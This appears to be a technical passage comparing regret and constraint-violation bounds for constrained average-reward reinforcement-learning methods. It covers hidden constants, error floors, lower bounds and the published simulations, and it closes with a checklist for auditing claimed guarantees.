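Violation has a different maximum from regret, bT, because utility can't be negative. Here bT is T/2. The violation bound is κ times the regret bound, apart from a small term, so it falls below T/2 much sooner, at about 1.3 million steps. At 39 million steps the violation bound is 0.1T, which guarantees an average utility of at least 0.4.

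If the operator has a safe fallback policy, a useful regret bound must be below that policy's regret, not just below T. In the toy server, always spreading the work has a regret of 0.2T, causes no violation, and requires no learning. The clipped method's regret bound for that server falls below T at about 92,000 steps, but below 0.2T only at about 4.4 million. For shorter runs, the theorem is no reason to choose the learner over the fallback.

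### Comparing methods with different exponents

The block method of Ghosh and colleagues has the worse exponent, 3/4. With its factor of 1 plus the reward span, its regret bound in the running example is

6 × (10T)^(3/4)

which falls below T at about 1.3 million steps, 30 times sooner than the clipped method's bound.

The proof shows that the printed bound does not hide a large factor of 1/κ, which would have made this comparison unfair. The margin κ appears in two smaller terms, √(TH)/κ and 4√T/κ, which total about 74,000, or 6 percent of T, with the block length H equal to 6 at this run length. Errors in the method's utility estimates do not enter the main term of its regret bound, whereas the clipped method multiplies them by up to 2/κ.

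The clipped method's regret bound is smaller than the older method's only after about 4.4 billion steps. But its violation bound falls below T/2 at about 1.3 million steps, while the bound from the older method's proof, about 7.1 × (10T)^(3/4), does so only at about 41 million. An operator who cares mainly about the constraint could therefore prefer the clipped method even at run lengths where its regret bound is still vacuous.

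The table adds the other two linear methods. The epoch method also needs a mixing time and an exploration constant σ. The table uses 10 for the mixing time and 0.2 for σ, the largest value possible with ten features.

| Method | Regret below T | Regret below 0.1T | Violation below T/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint search (no efficient algorithm) | 25,000 | 2.5 million | 100,000 |
| Blocks | 1.3 million | 13 billion | 41 million |
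| Clipped blocks | 39 million | 8.5 billion | 1.3 million |
| Epochs | 11 million | 1.1 billion | 440,000 |

If σ were 0.02, every figure in the last row would be 100 times larger.

### The effect of hidden factors

A hidden factor of 10 in a bound increases the required run length more when the exponent of T is higher. A bound of c√T falls below T only after c² steps, a bound of cT^(2/3) after c³, and a bound of cT^(3/4) after c⁴. A factor of 10 therefore makes the required run 100 times longer for a √T bound, 10,000 times longer for a T^(3/4) bound, and a million times longer for the T^(5/6) bound of Triple-QA.

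A logarithmic factor alone can greatly increase the number of steps needed before a regret bound falls below the run length T. The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues multiplies the bound by a logarithm that depends on T, the number of actions, κ and the allowed probability of failure. With two actions and a failure parameter of 0.01, the logarithm is about 40. Including it raises the number of steps needed from 1.3 million to between three and four trillion.

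The ranking in the table is tentative because an unknown constant could easily reverse it. The figures are more useful for ruling guarantees out, because a bound that is vacuous with every hidden factor set to 1 is still vacuous when those factors are larger.

### Run lengths that the settings require

Some theorems fail at short run lengths before anyone evaluates the bound, because the algorithm can't run with the prescribed settings. The method of Bai and colleagues for parameterised policies is an example. With a hitting time of 100 and a mixing time of 10, the epoch length for a million-step run is

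16 × 100 × 10 × (10⁶)^(2/5) × (log₂ 10⁶)² ≈ 1.6 billion steps

Even without the logarithm, an epoch would last four million steps. The run must last about 2.5 trillion steps to fit a single epoch.

When the operator doesn't know the mixing time, the actor-critic method of Xu and colleagues needs at least t_mix^(2/ε) steps, where ε is a chosen exponent. For a mixing time of 10, that is 10²⁰ steps with ε = 0.1, or about three million years at a million steps per second. With ε = 0.25, it is 10⁸ steps, and the error over those steps averages 0.01 per step.

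At the shortest permitted run, T^ε equals t_mix², so the average error is t_mix²/√T for any ε. After a million steps, a mixing time of 10 gives an error of 0.1 per step, and a mixing time of 32 gives about 1, which guarantees nothing.

With 100 recurrent states, the factor multiplying √T in Satheesh and Aggarwal's bound for unichain environments is at least about 121,000, so the bound exceeds T, the number of steps, until T reaches at least about 15 billion.

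### Adding the error floor

For parameterised policies, the approximation errors must be added before comparing a bound with T. Suppose that the policy error ε_bias and the critic error ε_app are both 0.0001. The floor is then

√0.0001 + √0.0001 = 0.02 per step

Over a million steps this adds 20,000 to the bounds on both regret and violation, while √T is only 1,000.

The square roots also make the floor hard to lower. To reduce it from 0.02 to 0.001, both errors would have to fall 400-fold, to 0.00000025. With a floor of 0.02, the difference between the T^(−1/4) and T^(−1/2) rates matters little after a few tens of millions of steps, because T^(−1/4) is by then below 0.02.

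### How much regret is unavoidable

A lower bound helps to distinguish a hard problem from a weak method or proof. Xu and colleagues cite a lower bound of order √T for unconstrained problems, crediting Auer, Jaksch and Ortner. The bound also applies to constrained problems, because these include the case b = 0.

An example with two actions shows where √T comes from. One action gives a reward of 1 half the time. The other does so slightly more or slightly less often, and the agent doesn't know which. After T tries, the observed average reward still varies randomly by about 1/√T, so the agent can't reliably detect a difference of that size. In one case it will choose the worse action on a sizeable share of the T steps and lose about 1/√T each time, for a total loss of order √T.

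Unavoidable regret is larger in slow environments. Suppose each choice sends the agent for D steps to a room where the reward is either 1 per step or 0, and one action is slightly more likely to lead to the rewarding room. The span is then about D, but in T steps the agent gets only T/D independent trials, too few to detect a difference in probability of order √(D/T). Each wrong choice loses D times that difference in expected reward, so the loss over T/D trials is of order √(DT). This argument shows that regret must grow at least with the square root of the span, while most upper bounds contain the span itself.

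For linear problems, the known lower bound is d√(span × T), which is about 22,000 for a million steps in the running example. The joint search has an upper bound of about 158,000, or about seven times the lower bound. The clipped method's upper bound of 5.7 million is about 250 times the lower bound, so most of that figure probably comes from the method and its analysis.

Less is known about the margin. The clearest result is *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, by Wei, Li and Yang, who study tabular problems with a simulator that can sample any transition. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best reward using

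S × A × (span + transient time)/ε² samples, if the policy may miss the threshold by ε

S × A × (span + transient time)/(ε²κ²) samples, if it must meet the threshold

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the transient time bounds how long the agent takes to leave transient states. Wei, Li and Yang prove a matching lower bound for the second case. With five states, two actions, a span of 5, a transient time of 5 and ε = 0.1, the first case needs about 10,000 samples, and the second needs about a million if κ = 0.1.

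The difference arises because a safety margin that covers an estimation error of e can reduce reward by as much as e/κ. Keeping that loss to at most ε requires e ≤ εκ, and the number of samples needed grows with 1/e².

These results concern the policy an algorithm returns at the end and don't translate directly into regret, but they match the known regret bounds. The joint search allows some violation, and κ does not appear in its bounds. UC-CURL keeps total violation below a constant, and its regret is of order √T/κ. This suggests that the factor of 1/κ comes from meeting the constraint strictly, and that a method that allows √T violation might avoid it.

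UC-CURL's result rules out a general lower bound of order √T on violation alone, and Xu and colleagues list no lower bound on violation alone. The literature seems to lack a lower bound on regret and violation together for an agent in one unbroken run.

### What the simulations can show

The published simulations are small. Ghosh and colleagues tested only their epoch method, on the wireless transmitter described earlier, with ten queue lengths and two power levels. An average of 0.55 packets arrive per step, and the transmitter sends one with probability 0.81 at high power or 0.09 at low power. The reward is 0.1 at high power and 0.9 at low power.

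The experiment averaged five runs of 500,000 steps and included no other algorithm for comparison. With a safety margin of 0.01, cumulative violation kept growing for about the first 100,000 steps, a fifth of the run. With a margin of 0.1, it grew for half as long and eventually fell below zero. Regret fell at first because the early policies ignored the constraint, rose while the multiplier was correcting them, and then fell again.

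The theorem does not cover the experiment that accompanies it. The uniform mixing and exploration assumptions both fail, for the reasons given earlier. Even with the most favourable constants, a mixing time of 1 and σ = 0.05, the theorem also requires epochs of more than a million steps, twice the length of the experiment. The researchers used epochs of 200 steps and tuned another parameter by hand. The good result is evidence that the tuned algorithm works on this queue, and it suggests that the assumptions are stronger than necessary.

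Ghosh and colleagues also compare their plots with those of Chen and colleagues, who used a similar queue. They report that violation oscillates in the earlier experiment and never approaches zero, and they attribute this to a multiplier step size of 1, whereas their own works out to 0.2. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their utility functions and kind of algorithm, and nobody varied the step size alone.

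Yu and colleagues make a more direct comparison because they ran the clipped and unclipped block methods on the same eight-state problem. If each of the 1,000 blocks had the length the theorem prescribes, a run lasted about 32,000 steps. For a run of that length, the clipped method's regret bound in the running example is 33 times T, yet the simulated agent was already learning well.

Recent work on parameterised policies provides even less information, because the main texts of the papers by Xu and colleagues and by Satheesh and Aggarwal contain only theory.

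Bounds this far from simulated behaviour are unsurprising, because a worst-case bound must cover the hardest environment that satisfies its assumptions, and the toy server is much easier than that. If the server chose by coin toss for 10,000 steps, it would try each of its four combinations of queue and choice about 2,500 times, enough to estimate every transition probability with a standard error of at most 0.01. Yet the clipped method's bound for the same server is still vacuous at 90,000 steps.

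However, a simulation can't confirm an exponent over so short a range. Between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, √T grows by a factor of 3.2, T^(2/3) by 4.6 and T^(3/4) by 5.6. Five noisy runs will rarely be enough to distinguish these growth rates, especially if the early steps follow a different pattern. Plots of average regret can also hide an error floor, since a curve that levels off at 0.02 looks much like one that is approaching zero.

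A more informative test would vary the quantities in the bound. Researchers could make the queue slower to increase the span, or bring the threshold closer to the best achievable utility to reduce κ, and measure how regret and violation change. They could also compare the learner with the safe fallback policy, since an operator must choose between the two.

### Auditing a claimed guarantee

Someone who has to judge a claim such as "√T regret and violation" can work through these steps:

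1. Write down the full bound, including every constant that the proof reveals. Look for κ, the spans, the mixing time, the number of features and the smallest eigenvalues, which the short statement of a theorem often omits.

2. Check the assumptions against the actual environment, and find out which constants the algorithm must know in advance. For each one, ask how the operator obtained a value and whether an error in it would only weaken the bound or would invalidate it.

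3. Compute the prescribed block or epoch length, the safety margin and the minimum run length. If one epoch doesn't fit into the run, or the margin exceeds κ/2, stop there.

4. Put in the planned run length with all remaining hidden factors set to 1. Compare the regret bound with T and with the regret of the safe fallback, and compare the violation bound with bT.

5. Add the approximation error multiplied by T. If nobody can bound that error, treat the guarantee as incomplete.

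6. Multiply the statistical part of the bound by 10 and repeat the comparison. A conclusion that changes depends on constants nobody has calculated.

7. Establish what the bound covers. It may hold with high probability or only on average over many runs, it may concern the rewards collected or only the average gains of the policies used, and it may let surpluses offset shortfalls.

8. Compare the settings in the running system with those in the theorem. If someone has tuned the step sizes, shortened the epochs or changed the clipping, the theorem no longer applies, and the case for the system rests on tests of that system.
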